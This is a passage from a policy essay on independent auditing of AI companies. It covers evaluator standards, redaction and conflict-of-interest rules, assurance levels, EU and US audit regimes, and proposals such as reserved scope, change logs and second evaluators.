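AI evaluators have meanwhile written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), relies largely on a checklist that evaluators use to tell readers the terms they worked under. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it follows each part.

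In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum also published the open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organizations. The letter goes further than AEF-1 in places, but neither document binds a company that has not agreed to it. Some signatories would benefit if companies embedded more evaluators.

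Both documents are weakest on scope. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 chooses its own methods and tells readers if it had too little access to judge something, but it has no right under the standard to choose the subject. The letter calls for several evaluation organizations "across a range of priority risk areas", without settling who decides which areas have priority. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that every company's assessments cover at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. A fixed minimum would stop a company from negotiating those subjects out of an assessment, but this one doesn't include discrimination or emotional dependence.

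The letter says evaluators should keep full editorial control. SecureBio controls its own analysis and wording, and shows the company a draft so that the company can identify confidential business information. Anthropic's right to edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1 would not have met the letter's condition, even though METR approved the final text.

Under the standard, as SecureBio describes it, developers may not redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and the evaluator must say whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. The letter would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a "time-limited" process. "Time-limited" seems to mean that the company must finish its redactions promptly, not that the removed evidence becomes public later.

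A company can usually find a permitted purpose for a redaction. Anthropic's extensive redactions in November might well have complied with the letter of the rule, because details that could help a competitor are intellectual property. The same redaction can protect a training method and hide an embarrassing number. The rule would be stronger if someone outside the company, such as a retired judge with technical advice, decided disputed cases.

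The letter also calls for companies not to punish evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions, and for evaluators to have funding that would continue despite a dispute and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. These measures would protect an evaluator's finances better than its access, because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason. Bak-Coleman makes a similar objection to AEF-1. A fixed term would also help protect access.

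Most of Bak-Coleman's other objections concern conflicts of interest. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly, but its question about employment, in section 2.4(5), covers only current jobs. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister holds shares in the company, whose funder has invested in it, and who is considering a job there at four times the salary. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

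One of Bak-Coleman's real examples is the person at METR who had discussed a job with Anthropic. The checklist records "No" for simultaneous employment, so that question did not reveal the job offer. METR disclosed it elsewhere in the same report, under the general duty to disclose. Evaluators less careful than METR might answer only the specific question.

Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from financial or organizational control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman points out that the section does not expressly bar control by a competitor, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that examines Anthropic. Section 2.4(3) would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. But disclosure seems too weak, since a competitor could gain as much from a harsh report as the company could from a lenient one.

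Members of the project had responded to Bak-Coleman's earlier post by pointing to AEF-1. The open letter concedes that "far more work will be necessary" beyond the standard. It also sets stricter conditions than Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, including that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies.

The missing questions would be easy to add. Scientific journals already ask about jobs that ended years ago, and an evaluator can answer such a question without losing any expertise. Excluding everyone with a past tie would sacrifice much more of it, because the field is so small. Bak-Coleman cites a rule from two American heart associations that lets guideline panel members with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluator could likewise let former employees explain how a system works but not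 grade it.

SecureBio keeps some of its tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on tasks SecureBio has shared. It also gives companies summary scores, so that their engineers can't train a model to pass particular tasks. These rules protect later audits from companies that have learned the tasks in earlier ones. However, companies can't tell SecureBio when a task they haven't seen is broken.

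Nobody has tested whether evaluators that follow AEF-1 report more problems than others do. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have adopted it, but they were already among the more open evaluators.

### Levels of assurance

Anyone told that an AI company has "passed an audit" also needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.

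An auditor working at AAL-2 sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organization. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, and want companies and donors to fund research to make them feasible.

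Labels like these would have helped readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR based its October 2026 review of misalignment only on Anthropic's report, but had much deeper access for its November assessment. A casual reader might give both the same weight.

The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can resist deception. They are less informative about whether an auditor has come to think like the company, which the higher levels could make more likely because they require more contact. Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate proposals on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms. People would have to wait before moving from an AI company to an auditor or the reverse, and researchers would look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

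Of these rules, only the waiting period would take away much knowledge of context. An engineer who has just left a company knows where its problems are, but two years later the company may have replaced every system the engineer worked on. The rule against voting would keep more of that knowledge.

Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own measures of success and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American accounting firms. This oversight would create a threat of exposure, which AI evaluators whose evidence is secret mostly don't face.

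Some evidence for this proposal comes from accounting. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed American inspections and others in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported weak financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with what happened in Gujarat once auditors knew that somebody might repeat their measurements.

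### Binding and voluntary rules

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most developed legal model. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including the algorithms that decide what those users see. Each must be independently audited at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit it under this law for more than ten years in a row.

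The law sets the scope of the audit. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and kept certain promises it made under codes of conduct. One of those duties is to assess the risks its own service creates, so the platform writes the list of risks and the auditor judges whether the list is good enough. The platform's framing can therefore still shape the audit. Platforms must give auditors access to data and premises, and must not unduly influence their work.

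A platform that gets a less than fully positive audit opinion has one month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it will not. It must publish the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission gets the full version. None of the voluntary arrangements guarantees that a body with legal powers will see what is withheld from the public.

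The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption shows how scarce qualified evaluators are, and it could give companies a reason not to search thoroughly.

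Under the code, the developer picks the evaluator and settles payment by contract. Every signatory must consider four risks named in the code: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer's report on each model must document external evaluations. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Much of the code's protection depends on what "qualified" and "independent" mean, which is the subject of a workshop presented in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

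Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. Because the duty falls on developers, they will presumably choose and pay their auditors. The law resembles those of California and New York, which require companies to write and publish their own safety frameworks. If Illinois auditors mainly check whether a company follows its framework, the company will have set much of the audit's scope itself.

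The companies that signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026 promised to watch for risks, put their own safeguards in place and have outsiders check that these work. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the safeguards it checks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

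The companies use their own definitions of an independent evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise, hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it. It is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it may meet Anthropic's criteria, but it would struggle to meet the open letter's condition about other significant business. OpenAI says its agreements with four assessors meet the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the accord is much weaker than what Altman had promised.

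| | Who picks and pays | Who sets the scope | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 (binding) | The platform | The law, though the platform lists its own risks | The audit report and the platform's reply, without confidential parts |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer picks; payment is by contract | The code names four risks; the developer looks for others | Often only a summary |
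| Illinois SB 315 (binding, audits from 2028) | Presumably the developer | Probably the developer's safety framework, in large part | No audits yet |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | The company and evaluator, by contract | Whatever the contract allows |

None of the four clearly takes the choice of auditor away from the company, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The binding rules mainly guarantee that an audit takes place, and Article 37 also guarantees that readers see a version of it. New York's experience with hiring software suggests that even these guarantees depend on enforcement.

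An auditor who must follow a statutory list may spend less time learning about a particular system from staff, and Desai worries that smaller developers could not afford the process. But a legislature could adopt the Gujarat model without making audits longer or more expensive, because it would only have to let a public body assign the auditors and pass the companies' fees on to them.

### Keeping part of the scope for the evaluator

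Even without legislation, an evaluator can insist in the contract that part of the audit, perhaps a quarter of its working days, be reserved for questions that the evaluator alone chooses. Otherwise, a deployer can remove a question during scoping, before anyone has looked for the answer.

In the invented example of the system with 40 flaws, consultation reduced the chance that a flaw outside the deployer's concerns was in scope to 0.2, and the auditor expected to find only 1.9 such flaws. Suppose that reserving some of the scope raises that chance to 0.4 and lowers the chance for flaws within the deployer's concerns from 0.9 to 0.7. The auditor then expects to find 3.8 flaws outside the deployer's concerns and 6.7 within them. The total is still about 10.6, but the expected number outside the deployer's concerns is now slightly higher than it was without consultation.

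This calculation assumes that the deployer's staff help with the reserved questions too. If they don't, and the auditor is only half as good at finding the extra flaws, the expected number of findings in the neglected half is 2.9. The auditor should therefore choose the questions but still ask the staff for help in answering them.

A reserved part would be particularly useful in audits that start from a company's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' claims about the safety of their models. An evaluator with some days reserved for its own use could also look at risks the company has made no claims about.

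There is little evidence for this measure. ORCAA found the problem with short answers at HireVue after asking open questions about how the system could fail, and evaluators at the medical school found unusual topics by asking students. These are single cases, and nobody has compared audits with and without a reserved part. Companies might also resist on security grounds, since they would be agreeing to questions they had not seen. They could still refuse access to a particular file, as long as the refusal was noted in the report.

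### A log of requested changes

While the draft is under discussion, the evaluator can log every change the deployer requests. Each entry would give the original wording, the requested change, the deployer's reason and evidence, and the evaluator's decision. For the bank's chatbot, one entry would record a new price list that corrected six answers, and another would record a request to replace "often" with "occasionally" because a regulator would read the report.

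METR's statements about its reviews are a short version of such a log. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues described the kinds of changes they made to their October review after hearing from Anthropic, but did not list the individual changes. The GAO comes closer to a full log by printing agencies' comments, as did METR when it earlier published two versions of the same review.

Logs would be most informative over several audits. Suppose a deployer asks for softer wording ten times in each yearly audit, and the evaluator agrees once in the first year, three times in the second and six times in the third. Each decision might look reasonable on its own, but the trend would be a reason to suspect capture. The three final reports alone would not show that trend.

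An evaluator that logs its exchanges with the deployer still learns most of the context it otherwise would, because the deployer can still say whatever it wants. Some of the deployer's staff may become more guarded, though, or make their requests by telephone. The evaluator could log those calls too, but it can't log an objection that it anticipated and avoided by leaving a sentence out.

Secrecy is a harder problem. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions in November were difficult to describe without revealing what had been removed. For such cases, the public log could list only the number of requests and their general type, and a board committee or regulator could receive the full log. No experiment has tested logs of this kind, but the GAO's long use of published comments shows that an auditor can work this way without agencies refusing to talk to it.

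### A second evaluator whom nobody has consulted

The most expensive of these measures is a second evaluator who sees the system and the records but doesn't discuss them with the deployer. The people who re-checked the readings in Gujarat had this role. They had no relationship with the plant to protect, and the auditors reported more truthfully when they knew someone might re-check their readings.

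Comparing the two sets of findings also helps estimate how many flaws both evaluators missed. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program. Suppose the consulted evaluator finds 12 real flaws, the unconsulted one finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The unconsulted evaluator found a third of the 12 flaws that the consulted one found. If it also found a third of all the flaws in the system, the total is about 24. Together the evaluators found 16, so about eight remain.

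This estimate is rough. Flaws that are obvious to everyone increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that neither evaluator would think to look for, which is a serious limitation when evaluators tend to worry about the same risks. Choosing the second evaluator from a different field would help. For example, someone from consumer protection could follow an expert on dangerous capabilities.

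The second evaluator will also make mistakes that a short conversation would have prevented. It might count the benefits agency's dummy claims as real ones, or miss the nurses' explanation of the late sepsis alerts. So the deployer should be able to respond to the second report, but only after the evaluator has filed a dated copy with a third party. The evaluator can then correct its errors, and readers can compare its findings from before and after it talked to the deployer.

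There are too few evaluators for a second one to check every audit in full. A second evaluator could instead check a random sample of the first one's conclusions and examine one subject that the agreed scope left out. The deployer should not know in advance which conclusions or subject will be chosen, since the Gujarat auditors had a reason to be careful with every reading only because any of them might be checked.
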